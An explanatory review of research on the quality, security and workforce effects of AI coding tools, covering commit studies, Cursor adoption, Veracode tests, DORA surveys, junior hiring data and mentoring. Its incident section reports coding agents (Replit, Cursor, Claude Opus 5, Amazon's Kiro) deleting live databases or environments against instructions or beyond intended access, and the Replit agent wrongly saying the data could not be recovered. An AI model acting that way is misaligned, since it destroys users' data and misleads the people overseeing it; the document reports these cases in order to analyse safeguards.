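Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) conducted the largest study of code labelled as AI-assisted, *Debt Behind the AI Boom*. They searched the histories of GitHub projects with at least 100 stars (a rough measure of popularity) for commits that named an AI tool as author or co-author. They found 302,579 such commits in 6,299 projects. They checked 99 by hand, and all were labelled correctly.

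The researchers ran static analysis on the code before and after each commit. They counted a problem as introduced by AI if it appeared only after the commit and on a line that the commit had changed. They then looked for the same problem in the latest version of the project.

The researchers found 484,366 problems, of which 89.3% were "code smells", such as unused variables or code that silently ignores every error. Another 6.0% were correctness problems and 4.7% were possible security problems. Two of the researchers inspected a sample of the warnings and judged about 86% to be real.

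Only 9.1% of the commits introduced any problem at all, but those that did introduced an average of 17.5. A small number of very bad commits can therefore dominate an average, and the ranking of tools depends on which figure one uses:

| Tool | Commits that introduced a problem | Problems per commit |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 7.5% | 1.30 |
| Devin | 9.4% | 0.89 |
| Cursor | 10.9% | 1.59 |
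| Claude | 11.5% | 1.95 |
| Gemini | 14.8% | 1.39 |

Copilot looks best in one column and Devin in the other, while Gemini and Claude are the bottom two in both, in opposite order. Liu and colleagues warn that developers may use the tools for different kinds of work. Each name also covers many model versions, so the table doesn't show whether newer ones do better.

Correctness problems, the closest thing here to real defects, appeared in 1,650 commits, or about one in 180. Most were references to something that didn't exist. In Intel's librealsense project, Copilot replaced a number with a named constant that it never defined, so the program crashed when it reached that line. A maintainer added the definition three weeks later. In Firecrawl, a popular tool for collecting web pages, the agent Devin passed a variable called "cache" that the function didn't have, and the mistake remained for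 42 days.

A standard checker finds mistakes like these in seconds, so how many remain in the code depends as much on a project's habits as on the model. Static warnings are also a poor measure of the errors that worry critics most, which involve two distant parts of a system.

The AI-labelled commits removed slightly more code smells (439,817) than they added (432,748), although deleting an old file also counts as removing its smells. But they introduced about 1.5 security problems for every one they fixed.

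Of the problems that Liu and colleagues could track, 22.7% were still there in the latest version. Problems more than nine months old were about as likely to remain (22.8%) as those less than three months old (21.3%), which suggests that developers either remove a problem early or leave it alone. A problem could also disappear because someone deleted the surrounding code for other reasons.

The study covered only commits that involved AI, so it doesn't show whether people would have done better. Human programmers also leave unused variables behind. Determining whether 9.1% is worse than average, normal or good would require the same analysis of human commits from the same projects.

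### Projects that adopted Cursor

A comparison over time gets around part of the labelling problem. In a difference-in-differences design, researchers compare how a group changes after adopting a tool with how a similar group changes without adopting it:

**effect = change among adopters − change among similar projects**

Suppose warnings rise from 100 to 150 in projects that adopt a tool, and from 100 to 120 over the same months in similar projects that don't. The estimated effect is 50 − 20 = 30 extra warnings. Subtracting one change from the other removes fixed differences between the groups, such as one having more careful developers, and trends that affect both. The estimate relies on the assumption that warnings would have risen by the same amount in both groups without the tool.

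*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), a Carnegie Mellon University study of Cursor, used this design. It matched 806 open-source projects that had added a Cursor settings file, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 projects of similar age, language and recent activity that had no such file. The two groups followed similar trends before adoption.

After projects adopted Cursor, developers added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but the gain was gone after two months. The decline in quality lasted longer, with static analysis warnings rising by 30% and total code complexity by 42%. Duplicated code and the number of commits didn't change significantly. The duplication result is some evidence against the common claim that AI makes developers copy code they should reuse, though He and colleagues saw signs of a modest increase in duplication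 among heavy users.

Much of the rise in warnings seems to have come from projects having more code. He et al. used a second model to separate the effects of a project's size, its speed and its use of Cursor, and found that Cursor had no significant effect on warnings but raised complexity by about 9%. They conclude that projects using Cursor may not have more quality problems than other projects growing at the same speed. Projects that adopted Cursor therefore had more warnings to fix, but about as many per thousand lines of code as before.

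This is probably the most useful null result available, and it shows again why the denominator matters. A maintainer has to deal with 30% more warnings however much the project has grown. But relative to the project's size, the result suggests that AI's code is not much worse than people's, at least for this kind of problem.

A settings file shows only that someone tried Cursor, and some of the comparison projects surely used other AI tools, so the measured effect would tend to be too small. The effect was larger in projects where the people who edited the Cursor settings also made at least 80% of the commits. However, some teams may have adopted Cursor because they were planning a rapid expansion, in which case the expansion caused some of the extra warnings. Most of the projects were small, with a median of three contributors, and companies with compulsory review might catch more problems.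 The projects also used tools from 2024 and early 2025.

He and colleagues also found that complexity and warnings slow later work. Doubling a project's complexity reduced the number of lines developers added afterwards by 64.5%. This helps explain why the initial gain in speed didn't last. But complexity would have to triple to cancel the whole benefit, so they suspect many developers also stopped using Cursor.

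Experienced developers may bear most of this burden. Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, studied the arrival of GitHub Copilot in open-source projects. They attribute the fall in experienced developers' productivity to shortcuts that make later work harder and to more maintenance. The study covered 2,755 projects, according to SUFE's *AI productivity gains may come at the expense of quality and sustainability* (2025).

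### Fewer or more serious defects

Studies of actual defects inside companies are rare because few companies share their records. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Promise and Peril of AI-Assisted Programming*, used the internal development logs of a large Chinese car manufacturer that had introduced an assistant similar to Copilot. They used a difference-in-differences design and measured defect density (defects per unit of code) and the severity of each defect.

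The assistant didn't significantly reduce defect density, but the defects that did occur were more severe. If both results hold, a company that tracked only the number of defects would see no change while its customers had more serious problems. In a hypothetical case, a thousand lines might contain ten defects both before and after the company adopted the assistant, but two of them could now stop the program instead of one.

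One explanation is that the assistant prevents simple slips, such as a misspelled name, but adds a few deeper mistakes. The results by feature partly support this. Defect density was lower and severity was higher when developers let the assistant complete their code as they typed, but both were higher when they used it as a chatbot.

Banning the chatbot on this evidence would be a mistake, because developers probably type simple code with the help of completion and open a chat when they are stuck, so the functions written with chat may have been harder from the start. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues' overall comparison is more reliable than the one between features. Still, the result on severity deserves more attention than it gets, because nearly every other study here counts trivial and disastrous faults equally or sorts them by a scanner's label.

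### Vulnerabilities

Security tests offer the best record of how results change between generations of models. Veracode gives models 80 short code-completion tasks and scans the results for security flaws. Each task can be completed in a safe or an unsafe way. For example, a task might ask for a database search that uses text typed by a visitor. If the code inserts that text directly into the database command, it lets an attacker in.

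In 2025, models introduced a well-known type of vulnerability in 45% of tests, according to Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025). This is the failure rate on tasks chosen because failure was possible. Most code doesn't involve a choice between a secure and an insecure option, so the figure doesn't measure the share of all AI code that is insecure, though people often quote it that way.

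Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, collected 7,703 files from GitHub that credited an AI tool and scanned them for known types of security weakness. They found none in 87.9% of the files. The remaining 12.1% contained 4,241 weaknesses, an average of between four and five per file. Python code credited to Copilot had one weakness per 1,739 lines. ChatGPT had written more than 90% of the files, so the results mostly reflect code that people pasted from a chatbot and provide little evidence about agents.

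Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) reports an average pass rate of 56%, virtually the same as a year earlier, even though nearly all the code now compiles. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed 68% of the time, and six of the 11 new models scored between 50% and 53%. Models that reason before they answer did somewhat better than those that don't (56% against 51%). Models built for coding did no better than general ones. Java had the lowest pass rate, at 30%, but was also the only language with a steady upward trend.

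Veracode's average scores are 53% for large models, 51% for medium ones and 51% for small ones. No mixture of those three can produce the headline figure of 56%, so that figure must come from a different set of models or tests. An average over models gives an obscure model as much weight as one that millions of developers use, so it can stay flat while the code that people merge gets safer or more dangerous.

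Results for the leading models are better, but they don't show steady progress either. MSP Channel's *Why LLMs are plateauing* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 reasoning models passed 70% or more of security tests, compared with 50% to 60% for earlier generations. GPT-5-chat, which doesn't reason first, passed 52%. If these results are comparable with Veracode's latest tests, GPT-5.5 did no better than its predecessor from a year earlier, even though models improved greatly on most other measures of coding ability over that year.

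Veracode tests models with no security instructions, no tools and no second attempt. An agent at a company can run a scanner, read the warnings and correct its own code, and a good harness makes it do so. The flat scores suggest that models still don't choose the safe option by default, a finding Veracode has reason to emphasise because it sells code scanning. The scores don't measure how many vulnerabilities remain after an ordinary development process. They also predate the models released in the autumn of 2026.

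### How stable are releases?

DORA, a research group at Google, has surveyed developers about releases for years. It measures throughput (how quickly a team delivers changes) and instability (how often those changes cause trouble). In 2024, it found that every 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 7.2% lower stability and 1.5% lower throughput, according to TechTarget.

Google's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) surveyed almost 5,000 people in June and July 2025. Teams that used more AI now delivered faster, reversing the previous year's result, but their releases were still less stable. As RedMonk (2025) quotes the report, when two people have the same traits, environment and processes, the one with higher AI adoption will report more instability, but also greater personal effectiveness and better organisational performance.

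Google's explanation is that AI increases the number of changes, and that teams without strong automated tests and quick feedback can't handle them. Google Cloud (2025) adds that teams with systems of loosely connected parts benefit, while those with tightly connected systems see little or no gain. In a tightly connected system, a change to one part often breaks another, as the date fix did.

These survey answers come from a single point in time, so they can't establish that AI caused the instability. Companies under pressure to release quickly may both adopt more AI and break more things. But the respondents who reported more instability were otherwise positive about AI, so it's less likely that they were just complaining about it.

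DORA's next report, from May 2026, is about return on investment. According to 7ynk3r's summary, the change failure rate in the report's model rises from 5% to 6% after a company adopts AI. That is one extra failure per hundred changes, or a 20% increase in the rate. If the company also released 20% more changes, it would have 44% more failures (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44), close to the increase in incidents that Cortex's figures imply. DevOps Paradox's podcast *DOP 365* (2026) summarizes the report as a warning that AI without good engineering only enlarges a company's existing problems.

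Faros disputes the idea that good engineering protects a company. In its data, organisations that had strong practices before AI suffered the same decline in quality as the rest. Faros argues that surveys capture how productive developers feel and miss the faults that appear later. This criticism is fair in general, and METR's trial showed how wrong developers can be about their own productivity, but DORA's respondents did report the instability. Faros and DORA could both be right if practices that were good enough for human-written code became inadequate once there was much more code.

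The most encouraging recent data support DORA's side of this argument. CircleCI, which runs automatic tests for other companies, describes results from more than 22 million test runs in August 2026 in its newsletter article *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026). At the start of the year, oversized AI changes and broken builds were overwhelming many teams. By August, the success rate on the main version of the code had recovered from a five-year low, and developers were repairing failures faster, even though teams were running more checks on each change.

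The improvement may come from better models, better habits or both. CircleCI benefits commercially when companies run more tests, and a successful run means only that the tests passed, as they did for the date fix. But the recovery is evidence against the prediction that quality would keep getting worse as developers used more AI. It is consistent with the results at the company that doubled its output, where the share of changes that developers reversed fell slightly.

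### What range the better studies support

Once the estimates are sorted by what they divide by, they disagree much less:

| Measured per | Estimated effect of AI |
|---|---|
| Line of code | No clear change in warnings (He and colleagues) or defects (Zhang and colleagues); 15% fewer bugs implied by Faros |
| Change | 24% more incidents (Cortex), 29% more bugs (Faros), 68% more review issues (CodeRabbit) |
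| Developer or project | 30% more warnings (He and colleagues), 48% more incidents (Cortex), 54% more bugs (Faros) |

The studies by He and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues have the strongest designs, because they compare adopters with similar groups that hadn't adopted the tool. Their results range from no detectable change in problems per line to about a third more problems per project, with some evidence that the defects are more serious. The companies' own data suggest a larger increase, of around half per developer, but they lack a proper comparison group and come from firms that sell a remedy. None of this evidence supports the claim that AI code is several times as faulty as human code, or the claim that AI has made software more reliable.

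All of these estimates also describe tools from before mid-2026, most of them from 2024 and 2025. Agents now write much more of the code and make fewer mistakes per task, so the true figures for late 2026 could fall above or below this range.

A decisive study would start with better records. The editor or agent would log which model wrote each line and how much of it a person then changed, so researchers wouldn't have to guess from commit messages. Someone would note the type of task and its expected difficulty before the work began, as METR did in its trials. The records would also include the length of each change and whether a person, a model or nobody reviewed it.

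The researchers would then follow every change for perhaps a year and trace each confirmed defect to its origin. A common shortcut is to attribute a defect to whoever last wrote the lines that the bug fix changed. In the invoicing case, if a developer stopped the payment demands by adding a check to the reminder job, researchers using this shortcut would blame the person who wrote the job years ago, although the new date function caused the defect. People who know the system would have to examine at least the serious cases, without being told who or what had written the code.

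Studies of defect rates would also have to account for how hard a company looks for defects. If AI reviewers start to find old bugs that nobody had noticed, the number of recorded bugs will rise even as the software improves. Counts of failures that customers experience are less affected by this than counts of bugs reported by a tool. Rating defects by severity would keep a misaligned column from counting as much as a lost payment.

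Finally, studies should randomly assign how developers use AI. Few developers will now agree to work without it, but a company could assign teams different models, levels of agent freedom or review rules. That wouldn't measure the total effect of AI, but it would show which arrangement lets the fewest defects through, which is the more practical question.

The study would have to be large. Suppose 1% of changes normally cause a serious defect, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 1.2%. A standard approximation gives the number of changes they need in each group, where *p* is the average of the two rates and *d* is the difference between them:

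**n ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d² = 16 × 0.011 × 0.989 ÷ 0.002² ≈ 43,500**

No trial so far has included nearly that many changes, but 2,000 developers who each merge three changes a week would produce enough for both groups in about 15 weeks. Assigning whole teams would require more changes, because changes from the same team tend to resemble one another. Several of the companies that publish figures on AI and quality already handle this many changes. They would mainly have to add random assignment and publish the result even if it showed no difference.

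## Surveys and job data on the supply of experienced developers

Developers who use AI produce more code, which someone has to check. Senior developers are best placed to do this, and nearly all of them learned in paid jobs as juniors. A fall in junior hiring would therefore eventually reduce the number of seniors. The experiments on learning can't detect such a fall because they measured what people learned from a task, not whether anyone would employ them.

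### Young workers in occupations exposed to AI

The main evidence on hiring comes from American payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. They sorted occupations into five groups by how far a language model could take over their tasks. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. The researchers combine these changes into a single shortfall:

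**1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 0.19**

Employment of young workers in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been had it kept pace with the rest. By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no such gap. The number of workers aged 35 to 49 in the same occupations grew by about 10%.

This gap arose because firms hired fewer young workers, not because they dismissed them. Young workers already in jobs exposed to AI became less likely to leave. Junior developers who have a job can still learn from it, but graduates looking for one have fewer places to start.

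The 19% is an average over all the most exposed occupations, which include customer service, accounting and reception work as well as programming. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do count software development among the occupations where young people's employment has declined substantially.

After ChatGPT came out, base pay grew somewhat faster for developers aged 22 to 25 than for older ones, though the difference has since narrowed. If companies no longer wanted beginners, their pay should have lagged. But average pay for beginners also rises when firms stop hiring the lowest-paid ones and keep the best-paid.

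### Is the whole profession shrinking?

In *AI and Coder Employment*, Crane and Soto (2026), economists at the US Federal Reserve Board, used a monthly government survey of households to study programmers of all ages. They found that the number of programmers grew by about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT's release and by about 1% a year afterwards.

The number of coders grew about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than before ChatGPT, even after Crane and Soto adjusted for the possibility that some of the industries that employ coders had a bad few years. To make this adjustment, they calculated how many coders there would be if coders had remained the same share of each industry's workforce as it grew or shrank.

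Together with the payroll data, this suggests that the profession is still growing slightly but getting older. For a few years that could even help with code review, since a larger share of developers would have the experience to do it.

Some economists expect demand for developers to grow. TPRI (2026), a Boston University research group, argues that AI makes software cheaper and better, so people may buy so much more of it that companies need more developers. Crane and Soto accept that this could happen, particularly in the long run, but don't think anyone can know in advance whether demand will rise enough. More jobs for developers wouldn't guarantee more jobs for beginners, because companies could give the extra work to experienced developers who use agents.

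### France, Sweden and Canada

In *Generative AI*, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found a similar pattern in France. In March 2026, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 were 28% below their November 2022 level in the most exposed occupations and 7.5% below it in the least exposed, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. But departures of young people from permanent jobs also fell, by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed. Firms that used AI heavily employed about as many people as would be expected from a comparison with other firms.

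Some of the fall in hiring may come from fewer people leaving their jobs, since firms then need fewer replacements. Young people who already have jobs may stay long enough to learn the system well, while fewer newcomers join them. The French occupations are also a poor match for software development, since the most exposed ones include translators, journalists and word-processing operators.

A weaker economy explains most of the overall fall in job advertisements in Sweden, according to Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026). But in occupations exposed to AI, younger people are finding it harder to get jobs, while employment among older workers is rising.

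The Canadian results fit an AI explanation less well. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026) reports that Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a cause affecting young workers in general.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and taxes

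American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. When borrowing costs more, companies tend to put off hiring, and beginners suffer first because they depend on new vacancies. Iscenko and Millet (2026) dispute the AI explanation, and at their suggestion Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested interest rates as an alternative. They compared young people's employment growth in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with growth in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates changed the gap only from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points, and the gap kept widening after rates had peaked. However, the sensitivity measure dates from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss what happened at software companies.

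Over-hiring during the pandemic explains part of the decline. By mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations had risen about 13 points relative to the least exposed ones. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points reversed the boom, which was over by November 2022, and the other 17 took relative employment below its pre-pandemic level.

Education weakens the case that AI caused the gap more than any other factor the researchers tested. When they compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap halved to about 9 points. Something other than AI may have hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or the adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect, because models are especially good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach.

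The ADP firms may also be unusual. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 13 points in their records but only 2 points in a large government survey. The two sources are much closer for professional, information and financial services, where the gap was 23 points in the ADP records and 21 in the survey. Many developers work in those industries, so the discrepancy matters less for software than for the economy as a whole.

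Another possible explanation, which applies mainly to software, is a tax change. From 2022, American companies could no longer immediately deduct the full cost of developing software, which made developers more expensive to employ. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that their results barely change when they leave out all computer occupations. This is good evidence that the tax change didn't cause the wider fall in hiring, since a tax on software development can't explain why companies hired fewer receptionists. But it doesn't rule out the tax explanation for young developers, because the check excludes them.

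AI is probably one of several causes of the fall in junior hiring, and nobody has measured its share for developers. A graduate whom no company hired in 2023 won't be a senior developer in 2030, whether the reason was AI or interest rates. The cause matters mainly for predicting whether hiring will recover. Jobs lost to high interest rates could return when rates come down, but those lost to AI may not, because models keep improving.

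### Fewer computing students

Undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science at American universities fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, according to Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026). Over two years, undergraduate programmes lost 18% of their students and graduate programmes lost 27%. The undergraduate figures imply a fall of about 7% in the first year (0.82 ÷ 0.88 = 0.93), so the decline was faster in the second.

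Undergraduate enrolment across all subjects rose by 0.6%, so students aren't abandoning university in general. That figure comes from the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026), and final figures are due in January. The graduate decline may have other causes, because master's programmes lost students across subjects. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master's Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) mentions new limits on federal loans for graduate students, affordability, and uncertainty about AI in technology fields.

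Computing was also one of the fastest-growing subjects until recently, so an 18% fall starts from a high level. Some of the students who left might never have become good programmers. Worryingly, though, students react to what they believe about the job market, whether or not they are right. If enough 18-year-olds conclude from news stories that programming has no future, there will be a shortage of graduates in the 2030s even if companies want to hire them.

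### Mentors who can't tell what newcomers know

A beginner who finds a place still needs someone to teach them. The clearest evidence of how AI affects this teaching comes from Google Summer of Code, which has paired newcomers with mentors in open-source projects since 2005. It pays the newcomers a stipend, and some later return as mentors. For *Mentorship, Interrupted* (2026), Xing, Feng and colleagues read the mentors' private mailing list from November 2022 to March 2026 and interviewed 15 mentors and administrators in the summer of 2026.

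Projects used to choose newcomers partly by giving them small, easy repairs. Mentors said they can no longer learn much about a newcomer from a finished repair, because an AI may have done it. One mentor accepted an applicant with a convincing proposal, then found that the person couldn't use Git, the standard tool for recording changes to code. Another received proposals that still contained a chatbot's opening line. A third asked contributors why they had made a particular change and got AI-generated answers.

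Mentors responded by interviewing applicants, meeting them in person and reviewing code more carefully, on the assumption that the person who submitted it might not have read it. These checks left them less time to teach. Some described fatigue, and one organisation left the programme because it no longer had the capacity for the work. Reduced mentoring could shrink the supply of experienced developers without showing up in employment figures, since the newcomers still have places and the mentors are still there.

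AI also helped mentors introduce newcomers to a project, coordinate and do a first round of review. One mentor thought it led newcomers to ask more subtle questions. How well a project coped depended partly on its rules. A ban on AI-written code left mentors trying to work out who had written what, which they found close to impossible. A rule that contributors must be able to explain their code was easier to enforce, and asking for an explanation is also a good way to teach.

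Xing and colleagues didn't interview any newcomers, so their findings about what newcomers understand are mentors' impressions. People with complaints may also write to a mailing list more often than people without. Three of the six researchers work at Google, which runs the programme, though the results don't make it look good. Volunteers in open source have less time for each newcomer than a paid senior colleague would, so companies may cope better.

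Bastos and Ribeiro interviewed 13 Brazilian interns and junior developers, who used AI mainly where they could check the result. They tended to feel more capable with AI but felt less ownership of the work, and they denied being dependent on it themselves. Those who felt in control reviewed code before accepting it, asked for explanations and kept practising without AI.

These are sensible habits, but the researchers found most of their participants through personal contacts, and people who talk to a researcher about AI may be more careful with it than most. All 13 had also found a job or an internship. Bastos and Ribeiro point out that models now handle much of the simple work that companies used to give beginners, such as short scripts and small reorganisations of code. Juniors who use AI only for familiar work still need someone to assign them unfamiliar work.

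### What engineering leaders and developers report

In July and August 2026, Undo, a company that sells debugging tools, surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders at large British and American companies with complex, critical software. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 81% said their organisation had had an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. Respondents also said that 35% of AI-generated code reached production before their teams fully understood it.

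The 81% counts organisations that had at least one incident, and large organisations make a great many changes. Suppose a company merges 1,000 AI-assisted changes a month, or 6,000 in six months. It would have an 81% chance of at least one incident even if only one change in 3,600 caused one:

**1 − (1 − 1/3,600)⁶⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.81**

A company that wrote all its code by hand could easily report the same. The phrase "linked to" is also vague. If AI writes half of a company's code, about half of its incidents will involve AI-written code even when that code is no worse than the rest.

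The 35% figure is more relevant to the supply of experienced developers but less reliable, because leaders were estimating what other people had understood. The survey also gives no equivalent figure for code written by people, plenty of which reaches production when only its author understands it. AI-written code may have no author who understands it. Mark Williamson, Undo's chief technology officer, similarly argues that an engineer whose agent writes a large part of an application in seconds may never learn it in as much detail as earlier engineers did. Undo benefits if companies worry about this, though he could still be right.

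Surveys of developers are larger, and their results are less dramatic. More of Newman and colleagues' respondents had noticed an increase than a decrease in authors who couldn't explain their own changes, but opinions were divided. JetBrains found that seniors hand more of their code to agents than juniors do, which suggests how juniors may lose chances to learn in everyday work. A senior developer at the invoicing company who once passed the broken export button to a junior can now pass it to an agent, without anyone deciding to stop training juniors.

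People can usually report what they do and what bothers them, but they are much worse at estimating rates and causes. In METR's study, for example, developers felt faster with AI but worked more slowly. So these surveys are good evidence that many teams merge code nobody fully understands, and that developers have noticed. They can't show how much more often this happens than before AI, or how many defects result.

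### When would a shortage appear?

Suppose it takes five to ten years to get from a first job to a senior one, and four years to get a degree. The dates then follow:

| Missing group | Would have started work | Would have become senior |
|---|---|---|
| Juniors whom nobody hired in 2023 | 2023 | 2028 to 2033 |
| Juniors whom nobody hired in 2026 | 2026 | 2031 to 2036 |
| Students who didn't begin a computing degree in 2026 | 2030 | 2035 to 2040 |

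The shortage would also build up slowly, because each year's new seniors are a small part of the total. Suppose there are 100 senior developers, and each year four leave and four former juniors replace them. If the number of juniors reaching senior level drops by a fifth, only 3.2 replace them each year, and the total falls to 96 after five years and 92 after ten. People hired during the boom that ended in 2022 will be reaching senior level until about 2032, so the number of seniors may keep rising for some time before it falls.

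Demand for experienced developers' attention can change much faster than their supply. At the company where He and colleagues counted pull requests, the number per reviewer doubled in little more than a year. A team there would already be short of experienced reviewers even if every senior developer had stayed. Over the next few years, the volume of code to check is likely to affect the shortage more than the number of juniors companies failed to hire.

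Models may do much of the checking by the 2030s. In Yang and colleagues' tests of AI review, a model released five months after its predecessor found about 50% more bugs. That trend can't be extrapolated very far, but the first missing juniors wouldn't have become senior until 2028 at the earliest, and many more models will come out before then. It seems more likely than not that, before a shortage becomes serious, AI reviewers will be better than most senior developers at finding faults that are visible in the code itself.

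This is harder to say about knowledge that isn't in the code, such as why the company never chases customers over draft invoices. Models could learn more of it if companies wrote it down, but somebody has to know it first. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) expect the profession to survive. If they are right, companies in 2035 will still need people who have spent years with their systems.

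A company that trains juniors it turns out not to need has paid some salaries and got some work in return. If it trains nobody and discovers in 2033 that it needs seniors, it will have to wait until 2038 or later for new ones, or pay heavily to hire them from elsewhere. This difference seems to favour hiring juniors now, but each company has a reason to let others do the training, because a trained developer can leave for a competitor.

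## Outages and software on which lives depend

A shortage of experienced developers would hurt most when something breaks, so the harm depends partly on how much damage AI's mistakes can do. In the clearest cases so far, coding agents deleted live data that they should never have had access to. Examples of outages caused by AI-written code are much harder to find.

### Three deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was partway through a 12-day experiment in building an application with Replit's coding agent, according to NDTV. Lemkin had told the agent not to change the code, but it deleted the live database and then reported that the data could not be recovered. In posts that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that restoring an earlier version had worked.

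Replit didn't dispute this. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised a refund. Fortune (2025) lists the safeguards that followed, including a mode in which the agent can only plan. The most important safeguard automatically separates the development database, where people try things out, from the production database, which holds real data.

The project was only days old, so the size of the codebase can't explain this failure. Inexperience may have contributed. Lemkin knew the rule against touching the production database but relied on a written instruction to enforce it, while an experienced engineer would probably have withheld access. But Replit's own setup gave the agent that access, so a beginner would have had to know that a restriction was missing.

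In April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026). *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) identifies the company as PocketOS and the model as a version of Claude Opus. Smith writes that the agent found an access key in the codebase during a routine task and used it to delete the database and its backups. Backups give little protection if the same key can delete both them and the original data.

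Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), describes a similar case from July 2026. Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it, and the developer's backups restored only part of the data. Opus 5 was one of the best coding models at the time, so using a stronger model doesn't remove the risk.

In all three cases, the access controls, which set who or what may change live data, failed. The agents acted without submitting a pull request, so better code review would not have stopped them. The deletions are good evidence that agents can do serious harm, but they provide little evidence about whether models make subtle errors in large codebases.

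### Amazon's disputed outages

Two sets of incidents at Amazon are closer to this concern, though the company disputes the press accounts of both. In December 2025, a tool that customers use to track their spending on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, was interrupted for 13 hours. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reports that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". According to The Stack, a senior employee told the newspaper that the engineers had let the agent work without intervention, and called the result "entirely foreseeable".

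Amazon replied that the cause was user error, because someone had set the access permissions wrongly. It said the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. Amazon's reply doesn't deny that Kiro made the change, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A person with the same permissions could have deleted the environment, but an experienced engineer would probably have hesitated to delete a live service to repair it.

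The second dispute concerns Amazon's shopping site, which had four severe incidents in one week in March 2026. In one, customers couldn't check out or see prices for about six hours. According to the Financial Times, a briefing note for an engineering meeting mentioned a "trend of incidents" and listed AI-assisted changes among the factors. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that someone removed the reference to AI before the meeting.

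Amazon says only one of the incidents it reviewed involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still describes the cause as unrelated to AI, arguing that its systems let one team's error spread too far. It seems fairer to say that AI contributed to the error and weak safeguards made it worse.

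Of these incidents, the wiki case best fits the worry about unwritten or outdated knowledge. The AI tool could read the page but couldn't tell that it was out of date, while someone who knew the system might have noticed. Amazon hasn't published how experienced the engineer was. Staff cuts may also have contributed. Amazon eliminated 16,000 corporate jobs in January 2026, and several engineers told the Financial Times that cuts had left their units with more urgent incidents each day. Amazon disputes that too.

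### Would senior approval help?

The same briefing note reportedly required junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for any AI-assisted change. Amazon says reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI are false. Roytburg, citing CNBC's account of internal documents, writes that the company planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site. Other companies have considered similar rules, and the idea deserves to be judged separately from the dispute over what Amazon did.

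No study appears to have tested such a rule. The best argument for it is that advanced programmers fixed far more of the hidden faults than beginners did in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. The main argument against it is the time it takes. Suppose a team has four senior engineers and 16 others, who each submit five AI-assisted changes a week:

**16 × 5 ÷ 4 = 20 reviews per senior engineer per week**

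Reviewing 20 changes a week at 20 minutes each takes nearly seven hours. If AI triples the number of changes, review takes 20 hours, or half the working week. Senior developers then have to slow everyone down or read less carefully, unless AI reviewers take over some of the work.

The rule also exempts senior engineers, who in JetBrains' survey hand more of their code to agents than juniors do. Once most changes involve some AI, "AI-assisted" hardly narrows down what needs approval. A better rule would depend on what a change could damage. At the invoicing company, any change to the shared date function, whether written by a junior, a senior or an agent, would go to someone who knows which parts of the program use that function.

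The database deletions didn't involve a merge, so requiring approval before merging wouldn't have prevented them. Separate databases, limited permissions and backups that an agent can't reach would have helped more. After the Kiro incident, Amazon required peer review for access to production systems, which addresses the step that failed.

### The outages of November 2026

In mid-November 2026, a series of failures hit Microsoft's email service, American air traffic control, several banks, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA). In *Yes, all these tech outages are absolutely related*, Allen (2026) attributed the failures to companies replacing veteran developers with AI-generated code, but the causes published so far don't support that.

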